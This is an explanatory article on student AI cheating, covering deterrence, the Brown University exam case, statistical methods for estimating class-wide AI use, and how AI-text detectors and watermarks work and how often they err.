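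That restraint depends on what students count as cheating. Brown's committee cites surveys from 2002 to 2010 in which about 90% of undergraduates considered using crib notes a serious or moderate form of cheating, but only 60% said the same of pasting text from the internet. Students may judge AI use as leniently as pasting. They may also see it as normal, since 59% of US teenagers in a Pew survey reported by Jewish World Review think students at their school regularly use AI to cheat.

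Time pressure increases the gain from using AI, as the last row of the table shows. A student who has written nothing just before the deadline is choosing between an AI essay and a missed deadline. The chance of a misconduct finding would then have to exceed 37.5% (60/160) for AI use not to be worth the risk. An extension, or a first draft written in class two weeks earlier, may therefore deter AI use more effectively than a stricter penalty.

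Worry about learning does not seem to be enough on its own to stop students from using AI. Among undergraduates who answered the Brown committee's questions, 78% of daily AI users were concerned that it reduced long-term learning. The respondents volunteered, so the figure is not an estimate for all of Brown's students.

### Pledges, warnings and announced checks

Most experiments on deterring cheating predate ChatGPT and measured copying or other kinds of dishonesty. They provide little evidence that honour pledges work. Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, tested 632 students taking online exams in India and 2,378 people doing a paid online task. An honour code reduced cheating slightly, but the reduction was not statistically significant. A stern warning that stated the consequences roughly halved cheating.

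An honesty pledge may even increase cheating. *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024) describes a field experiment at a German university in which students who signed an honesty declaration copied from their neighbours more than those who didn't. Close monitoring stopped the copying. A popular finding in favour of pledges, that people are more honest if they sign at the top of a form than at the bottom, has been discredited. The researchers who reported it failed to reproduce it in 2020, and the journal retracted their original paper in 2021 because of fabricated data.

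These experiments tested the effect of a single signature, not of years on a campus where students take an honour code seriously. But universities with such codes have become less willing to rely on them. Jewish World Review reports that this year Stanford began allowing supervised exams and Princeton began requiring them.

Evidence on announced checks is more encouraging, but it may not apply to AI. Braumoeller and Gaines (2001), in *Actions Do Speak Louder than Words*, found that warning politics students against plagiarism had no visible effect, while telling them in advance that software would check their essays strongly deterred it. That software could find the copied source, whereas an AI-text detector only gives a score, which can be wrong. Students who know this may take the announcement less seriously.

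Teaching students the rules can reduce plagiarism without frightening them. In *Rational Ignorance in Education*, Dee and Jacob (2012) randomly assigned college students to a short online tutorial on plagiarism, and those who took it plagiarised much less. A follow-up survey suggested that they had learned what plagiarism was, rather than become more afraid of being caught. This supports Carrigan's point about willing students, although it is easier to teach students not to copy without a citation than to teach them where AI editing becomes AI writing.

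There is little good evidence on whether rules, warnings and incentives discourage AI use in particular. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned students to a pledge, a warning or lower-stakes coursework and then reliably measured AI use in the work they submitted. The main difficulty is measuring AI use, since neither surveys nor detectors reliably show who used it.

Requiring students to declare AI use has worked poorly where it has been studied. Gonsalves (2024), in *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations*, found that up to 74% of the students surveyed at King's Business School in London had failed to declare AI use, though declarations were compulsory. Their reasons included fear of the consequences and unclear guidance. A blank declaration is therefore weak evidence that a student didn't use AI. Teachers can make honesty less risky by promising that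 declaring a permitted use will never lower the mark, and by keeping that promise.

### Whether to emphasise punishment

Brown's committee advised the university to "de-emphasize punishment" and avoid highly restrictive rules. It argued that nobody can check for AI use with complete accuracy, that norms will probably change, and that students and staff need to talk openly. It also cited research linking punitive or unclear policies to secrecy and shame. The committee still said that "bright lines around misuse" should be enforced.

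Critics thought Brown was lenient in its handling of Roberto Serrano's take-home midterm. The exam was closed-book (Fortune, 2026), but nobody could check whether students followed that rule in their rooms. Serrano called the administrators' response "meek" in *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat* (Whitford, 2026). The blog Why Evolution Is True (2026) objected to a remark excusing the students for taking advantage of the system, comparing it to telling them cheating is fine if they can get away with it. A Brown spokesperson replied that the university takes every allegation seriously and that Serrano had not supplied the details needed for a formal case. That may be a fair description of the procedure, but students might not fear a procedure that can't begin without those details.

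Serrano found a way to remove the benefit of cheating without proving that any particular student had cheated. With his dean's approval, he moved the final exam into a classroom and told the class that the midterm would count only if the two sets of results were roughly similar. Of the 86 students, 18 then dropped the course and nine others didn't take the final. The average on the final was 48.6%. He announced this after the midterm, so it couldn't have deterred anyone from cheating on it, but announcing such a plan in the first week might prevent some cheating. Comparing each student's own results would be fairer, because a class-wide comparison can take a good midterm mark away from an honest student. However, nerves or illness can also cause a large drop in a student's results.

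Social Science Space argues that cheating is a habit that students can break only slowly, with a support programme and "clear, severe consequences". Pomerantz (2026), in *Colleges Created the AI Cheating Problem*, sympathises with angry teachers but blames the incentives and culture of universities, and wants them to ask why students cheat.

The deterrence calculation supports having consequences, but not necessarily severe ones. If a panel hesitates to expel students on uncertain evidence, a harsher penalty may lead it to uphold fewer cases. Suppose the penalty doubles to 200 marks and the share of upheld flags falls from 20% to 10%. The chance of a finding drops to 3%, and a student who uses AI gains 3.7 marks on average, slightly more than before. The committee's point about accuracy is therefore a good argument against severe penalties based on weak evidence, but a much poorer one for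 leniency toward a student who has admitted having AI write the whole essay.

### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies could make cheating less convenient, and some have taken small steps. ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's guided learning are meant to lead students through a problem with questions and hints. Students can turn these modes off, however, and Brown's committee reports that the modes often give a direct answer with little prompting.

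Such modes may still help students who choose to use them. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, with one designed to give hints, or without AI. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it, while the hints largely prevented this harm. The study measured learning and did not test whether such modes deter students who want the answer.

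Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies suspended photo recognition in chatbots including Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi during the hours of the national university entrance exam in June 2025, so that nobody could photograph a question and ask for the answer. This works as a second barrier because millions of students sit the exam at the same known times, in rooms where phones are already banned. Coursework has no set hours, so blocking photo recognition while students write a two-week essay would mean turning it off for everyone else for two weeks too. Students could also type in the question or use another company's product.

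Brown's committee wants universities to form a coalition and use their purchasing power to make AI companies let them change default settings or turn off features that harm learning. A university could then keep study mode on in the accounts it pays for, but not in a student's personal account.

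## Estimating how much of a class used AI

A teacher who can't show that any particular student used AI may still be able to show that many students did. Suppose 10 students in a class of 100 usually score above 90 on an essay, and this year 50 do. If the class, the question and the marking are much the same as before, about 40 of those marks need another explanation. But about 10 of the 50 students would be expected to score above 90 without AI, and the teacher can't tell from the marks which ones they are.

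A teacher can use such an estimate to judge whether an assessment still measures anything useful, and as a rough base rate for interpreting later checks. It can't support a finding against any individual student. It also assumes that nothing else has changed, so the teacher will mistake the effect of an easier question or a stronger class for AI use.

### What students report

The largest survey of undergraduates' AI use appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley, René Kizilcec and colleagues used answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities in spring 2024. According to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California, about two-thirds of the students had used generative AI and almost 40% used it at least monthly. The researchers estimated that at least 9% of students had used it to cheat. The figure was 26% among daily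 users and 7% among monthly users.

Accounts of the survey differ on whether the 9% refers to all students or only to those who used AI. Kapoor gives it as a share of AI users, which would make it about 6% of all students. If it were 9% of all students, between 13% and 14% of AI users would have cheated. Only 7% of monthly users cheated, so a rate that high would require a great many heavy users for spring 2024. Kapoor's version therefore seems more likely, though these figures don't prove it.

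The survey is also dated. *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026), by Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University, notes that chatbots began handling images and audio midway through data collection, and that reasoning models arrived after it ended. Chan and Brownell also object to the question, which asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own, knowing it might not be allowed. A biology student who gets multiple-choice answers from ChatGPT might reasonably say no. The low 5% figure for biology may therefore reflect how biology courses assess students rather than how honest the students are.

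Chirikov accepts much of this, telling Kapoor that the survey feels like it came "from a past life already" and that its numbers are conservative. The difference between daily and monthly users may be less out of date than the overall figure, but it doesn't show that frequent use leads to cheating, because students who are more willing to cheat may use AI more.

Newer surveys show much more use. Ansari reports that the share of UK students using AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in one year, and HEPI found 94% in 2026. According to the blog post *Research paper* (2026), 84% of students in Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher's spring 2026 survey at one US university said they used generative AI at least once a week. These figures include permitted use, so they can't replace the 9%.

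Recent figures for cheating are harder to compare. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* cites a survey in which 29.9% of Princeton students admitted cheating on at least one exam or assignment, mostly with AI. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that 47% of surveyed Harvard seniors admitted cheating, but doesn't say how many used AI. Both figures cover any cheating students remember, so someone who cheated once in four years counts the same as someone who cheats every week.

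Many students also deny using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of how 70 undergraduates worked through their courses. More than half of those with clear patterns of AI use denied it.

### The list method

Researchers can make it easier for students to answer honestly by asking indirectly. In the list method, they randomly divide students into two groups and give one group four harmless statements, such as "I changed the topic of an essay after starting it" and "I studied with a friend". The other group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I submitted AI-written work when I knew it might not be allowed". Students report only how many statements are true of them.

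If the first group's average is 2.10 and the second group's is 2.19, the difference of 0.09 implies that the sensitive statement is true of about 9% of students. Nobody can tell whether a student who answered "3" has cheated. But an answer of "5" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of that student, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. With *n* students in each group and a standard deviation of *s* in their counts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*). The table uses *s* = 1.

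| Students in each group | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 9 |
| 3,100 | 5 |
| 47,500 | 1.3 |

The last row is about the size of the *Science* survey, if its students were split into two equal groups. In a class of 200, an estimate of 9% would have a range of −19% to 37%, which is too wide to be useful. A direct question to the same 200 students would have a margin of about 4 points if 9% said yes, but some students who had cheated would say no.

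A list estimate can overstate cheating as well as understate it, because careless answers can push it upwards. Students who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If a tenth of the students did this, the estimate would rise by 5 percentage points even if nobody had cheated.

Other indirect surveys give higher figures. Rismanchian and colleagues cite two in which 20% to 34% of college students reported using AI to cheat. They point out that such surveys don't show whether a student did so once or repeatedly.

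### The two exams at Brown

Comparing supervised and unsupervised marks avoids relying on what students admit. In Roberto Serrano's mathematical economics course at Brown, for example, the class averaged 96% on the take-home midterm in March 2026, an exam that usually averaged 65–80%, but 48.6% on the supervised final. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that only 59 of the 86 students sat the final, and 19 of them failed.

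Time limits explain some of the difference. Students had practically unlimited time for the midterm (Pascual, 2026, *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*) but three hours for the final (Svrluga). However, Serrano had used the extra time to set a harder midterm than usual. He changed some of the assumptions students had seen in class and asked them to show whether certain statements still held. More time would help with such questions, but it seems unlikely to produce 40 perfect scores.

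The final may also have covered harder material. Gioino reports that it had by far the lowest average of any final in the course's history. But a harder exam should lower most students' marks without completely changing their order, and at Brown almost none of the earlier order remained.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) compares the 59 pairs of midterm and final marks from Serrano's class with simulated classes in which nobody had help and everyone found the final harder by a similar amount. In the simulated classes, students who did well on the midterm also tended to do well on the final. In Serrano's class, the correlation between the two marks was 0.061, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fewer than 5% of the simulated classes had a correlation that low. Marks in Serrano's class fell by an average of 46.9 points, but one student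 improved by 4 points and another went from 100 to zero.

With 59 students, the 95% range for that correlation runs from about −0.20 to 0.31, so a weak relationship remains possible. The midterm marks were also bunched together, with 54 of the 59 above 90. This alone can shrink a correlation, because small mistakes then determine how students rank. Even so, the midterm marks were a poor guide to who would do well under supervision.

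The average on the final is harder to interpret because 27 students left. Pascual reports that 22 of them had scored 100 on the midterm, but the released marks don't fit that. The whole class had 40 perfect midterms, and 23 of those belonged to students who stayed, so only 17 of the students who left can have scored 100. That means 17 of the 40 perfect scorers left, compared with 10 of the other 46 students. If many of the perfect scorers who left had cheated, the average for the whole class would probably have been lower than 48.6%.

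A more sympathetic explanation is that some students dropped the course or did badly on the final because they were afraid of the exam room. Serrano had chosen take-home exams after a gunman killed two students on campus in December 2025, and two of the wounded were enrolled in his class. Pascual reports that many students still felt anxious on campus. That fear does not explain why the midterm marks were so high.

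The class was also larger than Serrano's earlier ones in this course, which had never had more than 30 students. Svrluga reports that Serrano suspects the promise of take-home exams attracted the extra students. A larger class probably included more weak students, which would help explain the low scores on the final. It would also make the midterm average even stranger, because a weaker class would have done much better than usual on a harder exam.

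Some of the cheating may not have involved AI. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* reports that students who often studied together handed in "absolutely identical" exams, with points lost on the same questions. Others may have used their notes in an exam meant to be closed-book. The roundabout proof that ChatGPT also produced is the best evidence of AI use. Serrano thinks at least 50 students cheated, according to Pascual. The marks strongly suggest that much of the class had help, but they can't confirm that estimate or show how much of the help came from AI.

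### Why unsupervised exams seemed safe in 2020

A similar comparison from before ChatGPT had a very different result. When Iowa State University moved its teaching online in the middle of the spring 2020 semester, Jason Chan and Dahwi Ahn compared students' marks on supervised exams before the move with their marks on unsupervised exams after it. They had data on nearly 2,000 students in 18 classes, including introductory statistics, engineering and veterinary medicine. SciTechDaily reports that marks rose slightly, but students who had been earning Bs mostly kept earning them. The result held for both multiple-choice and short-answer exams.

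Chan and Ahn concluded that cheating was either uncommon or didn't help much. A student who doesn't understand the subject may struggle to find the right answer on Google, even with nobody watching. With ChatGPT, the student doesn't need to know what to search for or how to adapt what they find.

The Iowa State result is limited because teachers may have marked more generously or given students more time during the pandemic. Chan and Ahn checked earlier semesters of some of the courses and found similar distributions of marks, which makes it less likely that a change in difficulty hid widespread cheating. The study also helps in judging the Brown case, because it shows that moving between home and classroom exams doesn't normally change students' rankings much. But using it to support unsupervised online exams today means relying on data from before ChatGPT.

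### Homework marks and exam marks

Most courses have no take-home exam to compare with a supervised one, but many have homework. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) proposes two measures. The first is each student's average homework mark minus their exam mark, and the second is the rank correlation between homework and exam marks, which is high when the students who did best on homework also did best in the exam. If that correlation falls sharply, homework marks are no longer a good guide to what students can do alone.

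Some of Serrano's colleagues have noticed such a change. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson told The Brown Daily Herald that he sees "perfect performance" on homework and poor performance on tests. Marks on Sylvia Kuo's exams have fallen in the last year, although the content has stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. These are impressions from a single department, and exam marks can fall for many reasons.

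Another, larger study by Chirikov found similar evidence in grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. In courses with a lot of writing and programming, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, according to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades*. Chirikov used each course's autumn 2022 syllabus to measure its exposure to AI, so teachers' later changes to their assignments couldn't affect the classification. The rise was 16 points larger in courses with a lot of homework than in those that relied more on supervised exams. This suggests that AI wasn't mainly helping students learn, since that should have raised marks in exam-heavy courses too.

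Rismanchian and colleagues had a better comparison, because their ten years of data covered two kinds of problem on the same online maths platform, ALEKS. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot, but its graph problems require them to read a plot and move things on the screen. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On college placement tests, the time spent on word problems fell only when students were unsupervised.

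A fall in average time isn't enough to work out how many students used AI. The study averages the logarithms of the times, so a few very short attempts have a large effect on the average. If AI cut the time on a four-minute problem to 30 seconds, using it on about 15% of attempts would account for the whole fall among college students. If AI cut the time to a minute, it would take about 23% of attempts.

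On problems that the placement test assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. In unsupervised tests, they rose by 85%. It is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students themselves that would move the two results in opposite directions.

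The estimated 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer under supervision is uncertain, with a 95% range from 2% to 44%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes it as a drop from about 80% correct to about 60%, but a 25% fall in the odds would take 80% down only to 75%. The researchers never observed AI use directly, and the practice and test data came from different students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although the result does not promote the platform.

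*Argus* (2026) uses a tool to score each student's homework for signs of AI use, then compares those scores with the student's exam results. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT was released, students with higher AI-use scores did slightly better in exams (a correlation of 0.161). In spring 2022 and 2023 there was almost no correlation. By spring 2026 it was about −0.52 on both midterms and −0.31 on the final.

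The change in the correlation is more informative than any single semester. If the tool only flagged the way weak students write, the correlation should have been negative in 2020 as well. But struggling students may turn to AI more often, so the figures don't show that AI caused the poor exam marks. We can also infer little about individuals from them, since students with the lowest AI scores averaged only 4.9 percentage points more in exams than the next group (73.6% versus 68.7%).

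School pupils show a similar pattern. The Decoder also describes a study that followed more than 26,000 pupils in central China for 30 months. Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their exam scores had fallen by 20%, while the time they spent on homework had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes.

### Making an estimate for one class

A teacher can make a rough estimate by setting a short supervised test on the same material within a few days of the homework deadline and comparing the two sets of marks. Homework marks were usually higher than test marks even before ChatGPT, because students had more time and could ask friends, so the teacher also needs to know how large the gap was in an earlier year.

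Suppose students used to average 8 marks more on homework than on the test, and this year they average 20 more. If using AI adds 30 marks to the gap between a student's homework and test scores, the extra 12 marks imply that 40% of the class used it (12/30). If it adds 20 marks, the same result implies 60%. The teacher can better estimate how much AI adds by having it do the homework and marking its answers, although a student who would have scored 90 without AI has less to gain than one who would have scored 50.

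Chance adds more uncertainty. With 60 students whose individual gaps have a standard deviation of 15 marks, the 95% margin of error on this year's average gap is about 4 marks, or 13 percentage points on the 40% estimate. The earlier year's average gap has a margin of error too. In a seminar of 12, one student who was ill on the day of the test could change the estimate substantially.

An estimate with a wide range may still be enough to act on. If between 40% and 60% of the class used AI, the homework marks are poor evidence of what students can do alone, and the teacher can stop counting them without accusing anyone. Serrano has decided that his weekly exercises will carry no marks from the coming academic year.

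## AI-text detectors: how they work and how often they err

Comparing marks can show that much of a class probably used AI, but not which students did. AI-text detectors seem to offer a way to identify them, because they score each piece of work separately. The teacher pastes in an essay, or the course site sends it automatically, and the software returns a label such as "AI-written" or a percentage. The best-known detectors are GPTZero, Pangram, Originality.ai and Turnitin, the last of which many universities already use to check for copying. All four are mainly for prose, and program code raises different problems.

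### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Suppose a student writes "She made a cup of tea and sat by the window". After "tea and", a language model might give "sat" a probability of 0.25, "by" 0.25, "the" 0.5 and "window" 0.5. The perplexity of *n* words is (1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*))^(1/*n*), where each *p* is the probability of one word given those before it. For these four words it is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8, as if each word were one of 2.8 equally likely options. If the sentence had instead ended "apologised to the neighbours", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the perplexity of the last four words would be about 11.9.

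A detector of this kind uses its own language model to calculate the essay's perplexity, and flags the essay if the result is low. It may also measure how much the predictability varies from sentence to sentence, because people tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GPTZero uses both measures. The method needs no examples of text from the AI that the student used.

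Detection based on predictability fails when people write predictably. The methods section of a lab report uses stock phrases, and someone writing in a second language may rely on common words. Some AI text is also less predictable than expected. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested four free detectors, two of them based on predictability, on scientific abstracts that AI had rewritten. With the detectors set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, each missed more than two-thirds of every AI model's rewrites.

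### Training a classifier on human and AI text

A classifier is a program that learns to sort items into categories from labelled examples. Pangram and Originality.ai both work this way. Nakajima and Mizuno built their own classifiers, which shows the steps:

1. They collected abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, when no chatbot could have written them.
2. They had 23 AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 of the abstracts.
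3. They trained a small language model on pairs of originals and rewrites until it could tell them apart.
4. They ran it on 30,925 other human-written abstracts and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them.

Because the two texts in each pair cover the same research, the classifier has to learn differences in style rather than topic. Pangram also uses hard-negative mining, in which the company looks for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and trains the classifier further on them.

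The method needs a large supply of recent AI text. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a classifier on text from the same model they tested it on, it typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. When they trained it only on text from earlier models from the same company, it still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 models. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%. The vocabulary of these two models differed the most from that of their predecessors.

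A detector can therefore work well for a year and then fail when a new model comes out. Updating it can also make it worse on older models. For example, classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The University of Kentucky (2026) warns staff that detectors' accuracy often changes within a semester, so a test result means little without the date, the version of the detector and the AI models that wrote the text.

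### Watermarks from the AI's maker

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds to text as its model writes it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and normally a random number decides between them. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who has the key can check whether the words follow it.

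As a simplification, suppose a passage has 20 places where two words would do equally well, and unwatermarked text matches the word the watermark's key selects half the time. All 20 would match by chance only about once in a million passages (1/2²⁰). With five such places, all would match once in 32 passages, so a watermark is weak evidence in a short answer. It is also weak in factual passages and code, where often only one word or symbol is right.

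Watermarks may eventually give much better evidence than a judgement about style, but few teachers can use them yet. Anthropic is watermarking text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, but in August it was still preparing a tool for checking text. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's tool can't recognise text from ChatGPT or show that a person wrote something. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's watermarking is mainly for images and audio rather than text.

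A watermark doesn't show what the student asked Claude to do. A light proofread changes few words and may leave too little to detect, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. An essay that a student wrote in Spanish and had Claude translate would look the same as one Claude wrote from scratch.

### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors give a text a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer students but misses more AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, found that raising Originality.ai's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the share of human texts it flagged from 0.27% to 0.11%, but increased the share of Claude Opus 4 texts it missed from 30% to 42%. Changing the threshold made almost no difference with GPTZero,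 because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1.

Products that return labels involve the same choice. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays of 250 to 500 words from nearly 7,500 applications to a US master's programme. Half the application years predate ChatGPT, so any flags from those years are almost certainly wrong.

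| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Essays flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 32.6% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 53.7% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 23.2% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 34.5% |

Nobody knows how many applicants used AI in 2025, so the last column is not a detection rate. But moving from GPTZero's strictest setting to its loosest raised the share of essays flagged by 24 percentage points in 2025 and by less than 1.5 in the earlier years, so most of the extra flags in 2025 probably reflect some use of AI. The loosest setting also wrongly flags 10 to 16 of every 1,000 honest essays, compared with one to three at the strictest.

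Even a small error rate adds up over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays, each with a 0.2% chance of being falsely flagged, has a 7.7% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.998⁴⁰). If errors depend on writing style instead, fewer students will be falsely flagged, but some of them will be flagged repeatedly.

Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that limit on texts known to be written by people, and compares how much AI text each detector still catches. When Jabarian and Imas set the limit at 0.5%, only Pangram met it without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. A university could run this test on its own students' essays from before ChatGPT, if it has permission to use them.

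Checking work with several detectors and acting on any flag lowers the threshold for suspicion, even if no one intends it. Nakajima and Mizuno tested 23 classifiers, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and the classifiers together flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts.

### Why early detectors earned a bad reputation

OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. At those rates, if AI had written 100 out of 1,000 essays, the detector would have flagged 26 of those 100 and 81 of the 900 that people had written. According to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, OpenAI later held back another detection tool, partly because of its possible effects on second-language writers.

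Also in 2023, members of the European Network for Academic Integrity tested 14 tools, including Turnitin. According to Newswav's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?*, all scored below 80% for accuracy, and the researchers called them "neither accurate nor reliable".

In the most influential early study, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The wrongly flagged essays tended to have low perplexity, so a limited vocabulary made writing look machine-generated.

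### Outside tests in 2025 and 2026

The leading products have done much better in recent tests. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human texts written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Average lengths ranged from about 80 words for product reviews to 970 for novel excerpts. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write matching texts.

Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages and 297 AI passages. The human passages were about 500 words long and came from blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages from short, ordinary requests.

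The other two studies in the table used abstracts of academic papers, which are usually under 250 words. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and new ones that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the articles. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts and on 400 AI rewrites from each of 23 models.

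| Test | Product | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 99% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 99.7% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 97% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 84% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 0.02% | 20–94% |

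The ranges cover different AI models, and the figures from Jabarian and Imas use a threshold of 0.5. A product with no false flags among 495 texts could still have a true false-flag rate as high as 0.6%, or somewhat higher here because Epoch AI took five passages from each author.

Results differ most on Pangram's detection rate. Version 3.3.2 caught every AI passage in Epoch AI's test but only a fifth of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's. Epoch AI didn't test Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts, which were shorter than Epoch AI's passages, and the AI rewrites kept the content of a human text. An essay that AI generates from a short request is probably closer to Epoch AI's passages, but a teacher can't be sure which models the students used. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 in September 2026, so neither test covers its current product.

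Vendors usually report lower error rates than outside tests do. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's false-positive rate on academic essays as 0.004%, or one in 25,000, and quotes Turnitin's figure of 0.51%. Outside tests also find that Pangram rarely flags human writing, but none is large enough to confirm the 0.004% rate. It would take about 75,000 human essays with no false flags to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that.

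Newer detectors partly overturn the early verdict that detection doesn't work. The best products catch nearly every text of several hundred words written entirely by a familiar AI model, and they rarely flag human work. But these results cover only a few products under favourable conditions, and most of the human texts in the tests came from published writers. The admissions essays are the closest to coursework, though the applicants had good reason to polish them.

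MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), an article that links to a detector company, describes a less favourable review, published in *Discover Education* on 17 October 2026, of 90 studies from 2020 to 2026. The review found false positives, problems with language differences, and results that varied considerably between products, which makes their scores hard to compare. Many of the studies must have tested products and AI models that nobody uses now, so the review is a better guide to how much detectors differ than to how well the best current ones perform.

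### Turnitin

Turnitin is probably the detector students are most likely to encounter, since more than 16,000 institutions license the company's software. But none of the four tests in the table included it, and the outside evidence on it is thinner and less favourable. When Bloomberg asked to test the service, the company declined. Good results for Pangram or GPTZero therefore don't show that a flag from Turnitin is reliable.

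MercoPress describes a February 2026 study that tested Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts, including student assignments, professional writing, AI text and mixtures of human and AI writing. Turnitin was 61% accurate and Originality.ai 69%. Mixed texts were difficult for both. The errors include missed AI text as well as false flags, so Turnitin's score doesn't mean that it wrongly flags 39% of honest students.

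The University of Waterloo in Canada also tested Turnitin's detector. *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), the university's notice, reports that the software labelled human-written text as 100% AI more than once. It doesn't give the number of texts tested, so we can't tell from it how often such errors happen.

A score of 40% from Turnitin's AI detector means it estimates that AI wrote 40% of the text, not that there is a 40% chance the student used AI. Turnitin hides exact scores from 1% to 19% because low scores are more often misleading, and it tells teachers not to discipline students based on the detector's result alone.

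Turnitin has also become more cautious about what it flags, and so misses much of the AI writing it scans, according to CalMatters' news investigation *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025). An English teacher told CalMatters that the biggest giveaways are invented quotations, which the software isn't good at catching because it measures style rather than accuracy.

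### Whether second-language writers still face more false flags

In November, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still used the 61% figure as evidence that AI detectors fail. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, is right that the students least able to contest an error suffered most. But the figure is for seven detectors from 2023, not the products that universities buy now.

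Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. At its strictest setting, GPTZero made so few mistakes that a gap like the one in 2023 was impossible. About a fifth of applicants submitted English test scores, so even if every false flag had fallen on them, GPTZero would have wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of their essays.

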